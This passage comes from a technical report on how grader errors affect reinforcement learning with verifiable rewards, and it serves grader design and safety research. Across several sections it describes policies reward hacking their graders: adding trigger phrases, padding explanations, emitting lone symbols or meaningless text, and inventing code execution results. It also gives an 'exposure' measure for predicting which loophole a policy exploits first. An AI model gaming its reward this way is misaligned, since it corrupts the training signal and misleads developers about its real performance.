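| math-verify | – | 63.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 63.8% | 81.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 73.3% | 81.2% |
| Tencent's 7B judge | 78.5% | 80.5% |
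| CompassVerifier-7B | 87.5% | 82.2% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 90.8% | 83.3% |

The 27-point gap between Qwen2.5-32B and CompassVerifier-32B on VerifierBench shrank to 1.7 points after training. This doesn't contradict the harm that Yan and colleagues saw from a judge that scored 81%, because Qwen2.5-32B's 63.8% on VerifierBench isn't comparable to that score. VerifierBench contains only disputed answers, and Qwen2.5-32B was one of the models whose disagreements were used to select them, so its score greatly understates its accuracy on ordinary outputs.

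xVerify shows a similar gap between benchmark and training results. According to Gupta and Joshi, it is far more accurate than math-verify at classifying answers, but using it as the reward improved the policy by only 0.8 points. They also note that policies learned to put answers in the format that math-verify can read. Some of the checker's false negatives therefore disappear during training, and a better judge has less left to fix. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, every judge beat math-verify by at least 17 points, so the benefit depends heavily on the setup. High accuracy is no guarantee either, since Huang and colleagues found that a policy exploited a judge that was accurate on fixed answers.

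These results support using a benchmark of ordinary outputs to rule out weak judges, but not to choose between two good judges whose scores differ by a few points.

### Hybrid graders and trained policies

The main benchmark papers don't test hybrid graders. Yan et al. tested a checker and many judges, but one at a time. Liu et al., Zheng et al. and Rosset et al. scored only judges on their benchmarks, and Yin et al. scored only programs. Li et al. recommend a pipeline in which a general model filters answers and a specialised judge then reviews them, but they didn't test it. None of these papers reports how often a checker and a judge are wrong about the same output.

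A developer can measure this by running both parts of a hybrid grader on every item in Yan and colleagues' public VerifyBench and counting the four combinations of verdicts. VerifyBench-Hard is unsuitable because its item selection removed mistakes that the screening judges shared.

In the drug task, these answer-matching benchmarks would also help only with grading the estimate. Yan et al. and Liu et al. both excluded proofs and open-ended questions, and Liu et al. also excluded numerical answers with an unclear tolerance. Benchmarks that test grading on single criteria, such as RubricEval and JudgeEval, are closer to the task of grading the written paragraph.

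Existing models or the researchers produced the outputs in all of these benchmarks, so none came from a policy trained against the grader under test. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks can't identify reward hacking, where a policy earns reward by exploiting the grader's mistakes. The closest substitutes for such a policy's outputs are the 199 invalid items in Liu and colleagues' benchmark and the 798 attacks in Yin and colleagues', but a policy may find tricks that neither set contains.

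Plesner and colleagues measured each judge only on the outputs of the policy trained with it, so a difference in precision could come from the judges or from the policies' solve rates. To separate the two, a developer could save a sample of outputs from every policy, have experts label it, and run every judge on the whole set.

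## Random errors in training: do false positives or false negatives cost more?

Graders with the same accuracy can make different kinds of errors, and random errors are the easiest kind to analyse. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct. A grader with random errors would accept every wrong analysis of the drug data with the same probability, whether the agent had read the wrong column or ignored the age gap. Real graders' errors aren't random in this way, but the random case shows how error rates alone affect training when the policy has no pattern to exploit.

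### From error rates to advantages

If a share s of the policy's outputs are correct, the average reward is

q = s × (1 − FNR) + (1 − s) × FPR = FPR + J × s.

A correct output earns 1 − FNR on average and a wrong one earns FPR, so the difference between them is J. GRPO divides this difference by the standard deviation of the rewards, which for rewards of 0 and 1 is √(q(1 − q)). Rad and colleagues show that the average advantage of a correct output therefore exceeds that of a wrong one by

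gap = J / √(q(1 − q)).

The weak agent's grader has J = 0.8 and accepts 14% of the outputs, so the gap is 2.31. With a perfect grader, the gap would be 4.59.

If J is positive, correct outputs have the higher average advantage and the policy learns to produce more of them. If J is zero, the policy drifts, and if J is negative, it learns to produce more incorrect outputs. In Rad and colleagues' model, any positive J eventually leads to the same perfect policy, so errors change only how long training takes. They estimate that halving J doubles the number of steps. This is roughly right when the policy solves about half of its tasks, but the estimate ignores the standard deviation. For the weak agent at J = 0.8, it predicts 25% more steps, but the gap in average advantage is only half what it would be with a perfect grader, so progress starts at half the speed.

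### Two graders with the same J

Suppose one grader has an FPR of 30% and an FNR of 5%, and another has the reverse, so both have J = 0.65. The table shows the gap for each.

| Solve rate | Perfect grader | FPR 30%, FNR 5% | FPR 5%, FNR 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.59 | 1.38 | 2.36 |
| 20% | 2.50 | 1.31 | 1.69 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| 80% | 2.50 | 1.69 | 1.31 |
| 95% | 4.59 | 2.36 | 1.38 |

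On hard tasks nearly all outputs are wrong, so a grader with a high FPR gives many undeserved rewards, which raise the standard deviation and shrink the gap. A high FNR affects only the few correct outputs. In this model, false positives therefore do more harm than false negatives on hard tasks, and the reverse is true on easy tasks, where nearly all outputs are correct. The columns mirror each other, so both graders need the same number of steps to take a policy from 5% to 95%. Training is slower at the start with the lenient grader and at the end with the strict one, so an experiment that stops early will favour the strict grader.

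Precision doesn't show which grader trains a model faster. At a solve rate of 5%, the lenient grader has a precision of 14% and the strict one 42%. At 95%, they have 98.4% and 99.6%. The strict grader has the higher precision at both solve rates, but the model learns more slowly from it at 95%.

The same calculation can help a developer choose how to combine a checker and a judge. With the error rates measured earlier on 10,000 estimates, J is 0.85 for the cascade and 0.81 for the conjunction. If the errors were random, the conjunction would have the larger gap at a solve rate of 5% (3.5 against 2.3), and the cascade would have the larger gap at 95% (3.1 against 1.9). The gaps would be about equal at 40%.

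These gaps assume large groups. With groups of eight and a solve rate of 5%, the strict grader would give no reward to half of its groups, and the lenient grader to only 4%. The policy learns nothing from groups that get no reward. When these groups are included, the gaps are about 1.54 for the strict grader and 1.25 for the lenient one, so most of the strict grader's lead disappears.

Many developers also add a KL penalty, which pulls the policy back towards its starting point. Errors then affect the final solve rate as well as the speed of learning. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that the final solve rate is lower with errors than without. In their model, the log-odds of the final solve rate equal the starting log-odds plus the gap divided by the penalty's weight. With a starting solve rate of 20% and a weight of 0.5, the lenient grader would end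 at 98% and the strict one at 77%. With a weight of 0.1, both would end above 99.9%, so the loss from errors can be tiny.

### Tests with artificial errors

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, flipping the test results at random. They used groups of eight, no KL penalty and five runs per setting. The table shows the solve rate on 594 other problems after 1,410 steps, compared with 12.8% before training.

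| J | FPR | FNR | Solve rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The sign of J predicted the direction each time. At J = 0.3, false negatives alone did less damage than false positives alone, as the model predicts for tasks this hard. Rad and colleagues link this result to their formula for the end of training, but that formula implies that false negatives do more damage at that stage. Without them, the share of wrong outputs falls as the inverse square of time, and with them it falls only as the inverse of time. The runs never got near that stage, so they don't show which error does more damage on easy tasks or whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up.

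Plesner and colleagues tested whether it matters how errors are spread. They trained two models on MBPP, which has three unit tests per program, and flipped results with a probability of 10%. In every noisy setting, both error rates were therefore 10% and J was 0.8. The scores below are the average share of tests passed on 90 validation problems at the end of training, minus a penalty for answers without code.

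| What they flipped together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| Every result in a group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All results for one program | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Single results | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Flipping a whole group reverses every advantage in it. If this happens to 10% of groups, the other 90% outweigh them and the average update still points in the right direction, at 80% of its normal size. Flipping single programs or results instead changes which outputs in a group look best. This probably explains why scattered errors did more harm, but most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs.

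Plesner and colleagues repeated the whole-group test with Qwen3 8B at higher error rates, with three to six runs per rate. Averaged over two late checkpoints, the score was 0.890 without errors, 0.884 at 20%, 0.870 at 30% and 0.806 at 40%. The 95% interval for the change at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. A smaller test on graduate-level science questions, with one run per condition, gave peak scores of 0.600 without errors and 0.603 with 30% of groups flipped.

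Other models tolerate random errors less well. In a study that Gupta and Joshi summarise, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, even though J was still 0.4. El Mansouri and colleagues found losses from 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model and the error rates. They trained without clipping, the usual limit on the size of each update. According to Gupta and Joshi, restoring it raised the score of a noisy run by about 6 points, so part of the loss may come from the training setup.

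*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, presented at ICML in 2026, tested whether extra compute makes up for grading errors. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and varied the number of outputs per question (the group size). Larger groups brought sharply diminishing returns and did not close the gap to error-free training. This is evidence against using larger groups to compensate for a bad grader. It is weaker evidence against Rad and colleagues' theory, which concerns the number of updates, because a larger group gives a more precise estimate of the same update.

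The same study found that false negatives lowered accuracy faster than false positives, the opposite of Rad and colleagues' result. Task difficulty could explain the difference. Language models of similar size reached 66% and 74% on GSM8K in El Mansouri and colleagues' error-free runs, so a large part of the training may have taken place at solve rates above 50%, where the model predicts that false negatives do more harm. Nobody has yet tested this by swapping the two error rates on easy and hard tasks with the same language model.

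### Correct answers that earn nothing

False negatives also matter because answer-matching checkers produce many of them. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 5,000 hard mathematics questions, with eight answers per question, and compared the checker's verdicts with those of two language models. On average, about 20% of all answers at each step were correct but rejected by the checker. Early in training, the checker rejected all eight answers for 50% of the questions, while the language models did so for only 35%. The policy therefore learned nothing from about 15% of the questions, although it had solved them at least once.

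Xu and colleagues then turned the grader into a cascade by adding TinyV, a small judge that reviews the checker's rejections. They chose 5,000 questions on which the checker was known to reject correct answers.

| Test set | Qwen2.5-7B, checker alone | With TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, checker alone | With TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
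| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Olympiad | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| Average | 51.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% | 60.0% |

Most of the gain comes from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions picked because their answers are hard to check. Averaged over the other three sets, TinyV added 0.2 points for the first model and 1.6 for the second, and the second figure comes largely from four more correct answers on AMC. Correcting false negatives clearly helped on the kinds of answers the checker used to reject, but there is little evidence that it made the models much better at mathematics in general. These false negatives also depend on the form of the answer, so they aren't random.

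### Precision, J or recall

Researchers disagree about which figure a developer should improve first. Gupta and Joshi describe the conflict as unresolved. They cite Plesner and colleagues as advising developers to put precision first, and Rad and colleagues as advising them to maximise J. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* recommends reducing false negatives, and Xu and colleagues' results support this recommendation.

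The current version of Plesner and colleagues' paper no longer supports the first position. They trained a policy with each of 25 combinations of FPR and FNR, but their method could not show which error does more harm. For each group, the program decided at random whether to reject all correct outputs and, separately, whether to accept all wrong ones. With an FPR of 30% and an FNR of 5%, neither happens in 66.5% of groups, so the advantages are normal. Both happen in 1.5%, which reverses the advantages. In the other 32%, every output gets the same reward and the policy learns nothing from that group. Swapping the two rates gives the same percentages.

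The penalty for missing code makes almost no difference to this, so any difference between swapped settings must be chance. The peak scores for this pair were 0.905 and 0.900. Other pairs differed by up to 2.6 points, sometimes in favour of more false positives and sometimes more false negatives, so a single run can prove little.

Plesner and colleagues also trained policies with two language-model judges in place of the tests. The policy trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge peaked at 0.871, and the one trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge peaked at 0.704. Both judges had a recall above 90%, but the smaller one had lower precision. This shows that high recall isn't enough. It also suggests that precision matters, but that evidence is weaker because the lower precision could be a result of the poor training as well as a cause, and a judge's errors aren't random.

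For random errors, J is the first thing to check, because nothing else helps if it is zero or negative. Among graders with a similar positive J, the better one depends on the solve rate, and the gap formula gives a rough ranking. Which error to reduce also depends on the grader's current error rates. A checker that accepts almost no wrong answers but rejects 14% of correct ones can improve only by rejecting fewer correct ones. Most answer-matching checkers in mathematics are like this, so reducing false negatives is sound advice for them, but it would be poor advice for a judge that already accepts half of the wrong outputs.

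### Correcting rewards with estimated error rates

If the error rates are known, the training code can adjust the rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues replace each reward r with

(r − FPR) / J,

which is the Rogan–Gladen correction applied to single rewards. For the lenient grader, an accepted output then earns 1.08 and a rejected one −0.46. Correct outputs average 1 and wrong ones average 0, as they would with a perfect grader.

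In ordinary GRPO the correction changes nothing, because subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that error-free rewards would have. They also use Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division. If all questions share one FPR and one FNR, the correction in Dr. GRPO only multiplies every advantage by 1/J, which has much the same effect as a larger step size and a weaker KL penalty.

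The correction raised scores in nearly all the tests. With a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%, Llama-3.2-1B scored 59.8% on GSM8K without the correction and 71.0% with it. But error-free training gave only 65.7%, so the correction must have done more than remove the effect of the errors. The change in step size or penalty may partly explain this.

With real reward models as graders, the correction added between 2.3 and 6.7 points in Dr. GRPO on GSM8K and at most 1.5 on code. In ordinary GRPO, it raised one score from 76.5% to 79.1%. Another run in the same table adjusted the rewards but kept the usual division, which by the researchers' own argument is the same as no correction, and it scored 72.8%. This drop suggests that scores can vary by nearly 4 points by chance, more than the gain from the full correction, though the researchers take it as proof that both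 steps are necessary.

In Dr. GRPO, an error in the estimated rates changes the size of the update but not its direction, as long as the estimate of J has the correct sign. If J is really 0.65 and the developer estimates 0.55, every advantage is 18% too large. El Mansouri and colleagues used 747 correct and 747 wrong answers to estimate the rates of two reward models. Their worst-case bound on the error in J is 18% for one and 24% for the other. The usual formula for sampling error gives about 6% and 10%, so a few hundred labels of each kind would often be enough.

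However, the labeled outputs have to resemble the policy's own, whereas El Mansouri and colleagues made their wrong answers by changing numbers in correct ones.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar correction and a second one that needs only the FNR. The FPR is not needed if accepted outputs get a weight of FNR and rejected ones get FNR − 1. Correct outputs then have an average weight of 0 and wrong ones an average of −J, so the update points in the right direction for any FPR that keeps J positive.

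This suits a hybrid grader, because a judge can estimate the checker's false negative rate by reviewing some of its rejections during training. According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues sent about 10% of the rejections to a small model. The correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the false negatives were artificial and depended on the answer's format. With real verifiers, it raised the score by 1.2 to 2.8 points over the checker alone.

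### Errors that cluster by question

These formulas all assume that the errors on different outputs are independent. But the checker may reject every correct output for a question whose answer is an interval. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, examined 24,998 groups of eight mathematics answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B and found a correlation of 0.53 between errors in the same group. At that correlation, eight answers give as much information about the checker's errors as 1.7 independent ones (8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53)). The correlation was near zero for answers with a unit in words, 0.47 for fractions and 0.66 for intervals and coordinates.

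Xin points out that this doesn't disprove independence within a single question. If error rates differ between questions, errors will cluster even when the errors on each question are independent. The figure also comes from checker verdicts, without human labels for the outputs, so it may partly reflect how often the answers were wrong. Xin ran no training, so the effect on a policy is unknown.

Clustering can still undermine predictions based on an average J. Suppose a checker grades half of the questions perfectly and rejects every answer to the other half. If the questions are equally hard, its FNR is 50%, its FPR is 0% and J is 0.5. The policy learns at full speed from the first half and improves on the second only if what it learns carries over. The theory instead predicts slower learning on all questions.

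Plesner and colleagues' whole-group flips were also perfectly correlated within a group, but they did little harm at moderate rates because they affected a new random set of groups each time. Correlated errors are a bigger problem when they affect the same questions every time. A correction based on the average J doesn't help with those, because it would double the updates on questions the checker already grades perfectly and leave the others at zero. A developer should therefore estimate error rates separately for each type of answer, and repair the checker where it rejects nearly everything.

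## Errors the policy can learn to trigger

Unlike a random error, a systematic error depends on something specific in the task or the output, such as its format, its length or a particular phrase. The policy can therefore learn to produce whatever triggers it. As the policy's outputs change, the grader's error rates change too, even though the grader stays the same.

Suppose 5% of the weak agent's wrong analyses end with a confident sentence that the judge always accepts, and the judge accepts 5.3% of the other wrong analyses. The overall FPR is a weighted average:

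FPR = 5% × 100% + 95% × 5.3% = 10%.

If the policy learns to end 90% of its wrong analyses with that sentence, the FPR rises to about 90%. With an FNR of 10%, Youden's J falls from 0.8 to about zero. A grader with random errors could also start with an FPR of 10%, but its FPR would stay there, so measuring the average FPR before training can't distinguish the two graders. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) states formally that the probability of acceptance and the probability of an accepted error both depend on the policy's parameters, so both change throughout training.

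### Delay, plateau and collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built errors into an otherwise perfect checker and trained policies against it. The task was to add and subtract several decimal numbers, so they could compute the true reward of every output. They trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The table shows the share of 500 new questions that the models answered correctly after training.

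| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output with a certain polite word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
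| Accepts any output that names a certain programming language | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues say that random errors and systematic false negatives delay learning, so the policy improves more slowly but ends up about as good. That description is a little generous for OLMo, which was still 13 points behind after training with 50% random false negatives. With systematic false positives, the policy either plateaued too early or collapsed, losing the ability it had started with.

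With the 10% tolerance, the policy had learned by about step 50 to get close to the right answer, and the checker accepted nearly all of its wrong answers. Almost every output in a group then received the same reward, so learning plateaued. A wide tolerance on the drug task could fail in the same way. It would look harmless on the outputs of a weak agent, whose wrong estimates are far off, but it would let wrong estimates pass once they got close to 4.2.

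The policy mostly added the polite trigger word to working that was otherwise sound. When it learned to use the other trigger word, the name of a programming language, it also began to write code and make up the result of running it.

False negatives harmed training much less, even at extreme rates. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, its FNR started near 100%. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to repeat English words in a way that confused the language detector. Both then learned the arithmetic. But if a checker rejects every correct answer in some field, the policy has no way to avoid the error and learns nothing from that field.

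The main results held across three random seeds and in a larger model, OLMo3-32B, but not all of them held in an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. That model never mentioned the programming language during training, so that trigger had no effect. However, it collapsed under most of the wide tolerances that had only caused a plateau in the base models. The harm from an error therefore depends on the policy as well as the grader.

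### Why a higher error rate can do less harm

To explain why some triggers cause a plateau and others a collapse, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger t. They calculate each output's advantage from its true reward and average it over the outputs that contain the trigger:

C(t) = average true advantage of the outputs containing t.

If two of the eight drug analyses in a group are correct, true rewards give each correct analysis an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. A phrase that appears in both correct analyses and two wrong ones then has a conditional advantage of about +0.6 in this group. The positive value means that outputs with the phrase tend to be better than average. If the phrase appears only in wrong analyses, its conditional advantage is about −0.6.

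They then trained OLMo about 60 times, choosing a different short phrase each time and using a checker that accepted any output containing it. They published details for four of these phrases.

| Conditional advantage | Share of outputs with the phrase before training | True reward after training | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 | To use the phrase in mostly correct working |
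| +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 | To use the phrase in mostly correct working |
| −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 | To solve the problem without the phrase |
| −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 | To repeat the instructions instead of answering |

The second and fourth phrases were about equally common at the start, so the checker's initial FPR was similar for both, but one led to a plateau and the other to a collapse. The last two phrases had almost the same conditional advantage, but only the more common one did harm. The rarer one probably appeared in too few groups to compete with correct answers, which collected most of the reward. Gupta and Joshi say the damage follows the product of conditional advantage and frequency. The four examples don't fit that rule, because the phrase with a product of −0.017 led to a collapse, while the one with −0.008 led to a better result than both phrases with positive products.

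Removing some of a grader's errors can make it more harmful. Egashira and colleagues halved their tolerance so that the checker accepted wrong answers on only one side of the right one. This lowered the initial FPR, but the policies ended up worse, especially OLMo, probably because one-sided errors reward the policy for consistently overestimating (or underestimating). On the drug task, a checker that accepts anything from 4.2 to 4.6 makes fewer errors than one that accepts anything from 3.8 to 4.6, but it rewards the policy for exaggerating the drug's effect.

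The trigger's reliability also matters. When the programming-language trigger worked only 80% of the time, the policies no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, they stopped exploiting it, and training was almost normal. A correct answer always earned the reward in these runs, so a policy that could solve more than half of the problems would earn more on average by solving them than by using a trigger that worked half the time.

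Errors can also interact. Egashira and colleagues combined the polite-word trigger with the rule against English, and gave the rule priority when both applied. Qwen switched to Chinese, which kept it from using the English trigger word, and was only delayed, whereas OLMo collapsed. Measuring each error separately would not have predicted either result.

### A more accurate judge that failed in training

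These errors were artificial, but Huang and colleagues saw similar failures with real graders. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with math-verify alone and with cascades that added a judge. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o also graded the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions. They used this reference reward only to check whether the training reward could still be trusted.

The table gives scores for the best checkpoint of each run. The first two columns are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, and the last is the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

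| Grader in training | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on Skywork-OR1 | Trained on general science |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| math-verify alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Cascade with an off-the-shelf 1.5B judge | 57.3 | – | – |
| Cascade with General-Verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Cascade with the 1.5B judge after fine-tuning | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

The cascade with the off-the-shelf judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, scored 2.3 points more than the checker alone and took 25.7% more training time. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned that judge on about 20,000 examples, which improved its precision and recall on fixed answers, but it did worse in training. At around step 450 on DeepScaleR, the training reward rose sharply while the reference reward fell steeply. The policy had learned to submit a single symbol or a long string of meaningless text,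 which would have looked like a sudden improvement from the training reward alone.

The score of 55.6 comes from the best checkpoint, so it doesn't reflect the collapse that followed. The training and reference rewards also diverged on the other datasets, after about 400 steps on Skywork-OR1 and 200 on general science. On general science, even the best checkpoint was slightly worse than the untrained model. But in a run with the discriminative judge xVerify-3B, the two rewards never differed by more than 0.004.

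The earlier tests with contentless answers don't fully explain which judges failed. The off-the-shelf and fine-tuned judges accepted such answers at similar average rates, but the policy exploited only the fine-tuned one. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to find the off-the-shelf judge's flaws. Luck can also affect the outcome. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which 5 of 10 runs against the same type of judge collapsed, mostly into empty outputs, so one clean run is weak evidence that a grader is safe.

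A policy can exploit a grader without producing obvious nonsense. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026), the policy had to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. The program was small enough for the researchers to compute exactly which facts about the request had determined the decision. One faulty grader checked only that the cited facts were sufficient, so it didn't penalize extra facts. After 150 training steps, this grader gave the policy 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true score instead raised the true score to 0.871 on average. One typical explanation from late in the run with the faulty grader cited eight facts when three were enough.

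The paragraph in the drug task would invite the same padding if the rubric rewarded relevant caveats but didn't penalize irrelevant ones. Arunkumar and colleagues also found before training that this grader preferred the worse of two explanations 21% of the time. Across their runs, that error rate and whether the grader tended to score too high predicted the kind of failure but didn't reliably predict its size, which varied between setups.

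### Predicting which error the policy finds first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, start from the idea that a policy can learn a trick only if it sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes rewards it. They multiply the two rates to get a pattern's exposure, the number of rewards it earns per training step:

exposure = outputs per step × share of outputs with the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts.

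With 256 outputs per step, a pattern that the policy produces 2% of the time and the judge accepts 61% of the time earns 256 × 0.02 × 0.61 = 3.1 rewards per step. A pattern that the policy produces 1% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time earns 2.3. Although the second pattern has a higher FPR, the policy is expected to exploit the first one sooner because its exposure is higher.

Exposure also distinguishes the two cases from the start of this report, in which the grader accepted 95 wrong analyses out of 1,000. At 256 outputs a step, that rate gives about 24 undeserved rewards per step. If all 95 analyses end with the same sentence, that sentence has an exposure of about 24, whereas 95 unrelated faults would each have an exposure of about 0.26.

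Lyu and colleagues tested the idea by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with a language-model judge as the only reward. They studied 14 types of worthless answer, such as lone symbols, opening phrases with no working and unsupported claims to be correct. By itself, the policy produced these only 19 times in 174,760 outputs, so they first fine-tuned it on data in which each type made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. Before training with the judge's reward, they ran each judge on 471 examples of each type and sampled 4,000 outputs from each starting policy for each level of difficulty.

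The 36 main runs used seven judges, including three without planted patterns. A pattern counted as exploited when wrong, accepted outputs of that type rose by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. This happened in 12 runs. The pattern the policy exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest FPR in 6 and the highest frequency in 2. In 5 runs it had neither the highest FPR nor the highest frequency.

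Exposure's advantage over FPR is smaller when predicting whether a policy will exploit a pattern at all. Lyu and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen exploited pattern above an unexploited one. AUROC was 0.974 for exposure and 0.937 for FPR alone. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers had an AUROC of only 0.379, so it did not help predict exploitation.

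They also tested the two judges from Huang and colleagues' study with the same starting policies. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs but the off-the-shelf judge in only one. The difference came from particular strings. The fine-tuned judge accepted two of them on 63% and 61% of problems, while the off-the-shelf judge accepted them on 13% and 37%. Averages over a whole type of answer had hidden most of this gap, so a developer should test the exact strings that the policy produces.

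### Why hard tasks are riskier

All 12 exploited runs used hard problems, which the untrained policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. No run on easy problems was exploited, although some patterns in those runs had exposures of up to 9.4. This is probably because GRPO compares each reward with the rest of the group, so an accepted trick has a large advantage when the judge accepts few of the other outputs and little or none when it accepts most of them.

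The table applies this to the two patterns in the example. A pattern's average advantage is its acceptance rate minus the judge's overall acceptance rate q, divided by √(q(1 − q)). The values of q are typical of Lyu and colleagues' hard and easy problems.

| | Produced 2%, accepted 61% | Produced 1%, accepted 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| Average advantage on hard problems (q = 21%) | +0.98 | +1.69 |
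| Total advantage per step on hard problems | +5.0 | +4.3 |
| Average advantage on easy problems (q = 64%) | −0.06 | +0.54 |
| Total advantage per step on easy problems | −0.3 | +1.4 |

On easy problems, the first pattern loses its lead because the judge accepts it less often than an ordinary output. On hard problems, it can lose its lead later. Once it fills most of the group, q approaches 61%, and the second pattern becomes the better one to produce. Lyu and colleagues saw this among six further runs with only two planted patterns each. Exposure identified the first exploit in all six, but in three of the four runs where the other pattern had the higher FPR, that pattern had taken over by step 300.

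Exposure measured before training therefore predicts only the first exploit. Blocking that exploit may delay exploitation only briefly. When the researchers repeated two runs with the original exploit blocked, another emerged only 10 steps later than the original had in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

The evidence comes from one small policy and patterns that the researchers had planted and knew how to detect. Their hard and easy problems came from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference. In the main runs, the policy exploited no pattern with an exposure below 1.92, but that threshold is specific to their setup. Huang and colleagues, whose policy found an exploit that no one had planted, generated 8,192 outputs per step. This gives a rare pattern 32 times as many chances to earn a reward but makes each reward a smaller part of the update.

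### False positives that did little harm

Zhang trained three small coding models on 250 Python exercises from MBPP, whose original tests accept some wrong programs. For each model, some runs used the original tests as the reward and others used the much larger extended tests. Zhang fixed the main comparison and its margin in advance. Zhang trained the first model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, five times with each set of tests, for 400 steps per run.

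The original tests gave 8.4 points more training reward than the extended ones. But on new tasks, models trained on the original tests were only 0.2 points worse than models trained on the extended ones. The upper bound on that difference was 0.75 points, within the margin of 1.5. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extended tests barely changed during training, from 14.5% to 15.2%. It didn't grow in 800-step runs with the other two models either, though a modest increase in one of them could have gone undetected.

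Only about half of the rewarded programs that failed the extended tests were wrong, but that still leaves many rewarded mistakes. In 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the extended tests, so the reward went only to disputed code.

Zhang argues that training selected mistakes the models already made and didn't teach them new ones. The untrained models produced the same kinds of wrong output. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task and recorded how many of those that passed the original tests failed the extended ones. This predicted which tasks would later reward false positives, with a rank correlation of 0.80. In the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different, so the policy hadn't settled on one trick.

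A wrong program that a grader accepts on one exercise usually earns no reward on the next, but a judge that accepts a lone symbol as an answer may do so on hundreds of questions. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) tested whether this difference matters by training a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems, with a checker that accepted one wrong answer to each. The false positive rate before training was the same in every condition, and the conditions differed only in how many problems shared a wrong answer.

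When each problem had its own wrong answer, the share of reward going to wrong answers fell from about 13% to 2.5%. When all 64 problems had the same one, the share ended at 16% on average, and accuracy was 84% instead of 97%. The 16% is uncertain because one of the ten runs accounts for much of it, but at a higher learning rate the share rose sharply in all ten. The effect disappeared when each problem had its own set of parameters. In an ordinary model, rejecting an answer on one problem makes it less likely on the others too, and accepting it makes it more likely. Li and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis for why earlier studies disagree, and it fits the contrast between Zhang's tests and the exploited judges well.

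Other differences could also explain Zhang's result. The wrong programs were honest attempts at the task, so rewarding them probably rewarded useful skills. The models were small, the tasks were short, and nobody had planted a trick for the models to find. A stronger policy trained for longer might discover a general way to pass weak tests. Zhang's finding is good evidence that a high FPR can be harmless, but it doesn't show that weak tests are safe in general.

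### Measuring exposure in a hybrid grader

Nobody has measured exposure in a hybrid grader. Huang and colleagues trained against cascades but did not estimate exposure, and Lyu and colleagues used only judges. The following steps for a hybrid are therefore inferences from those results and from how the parts combine.

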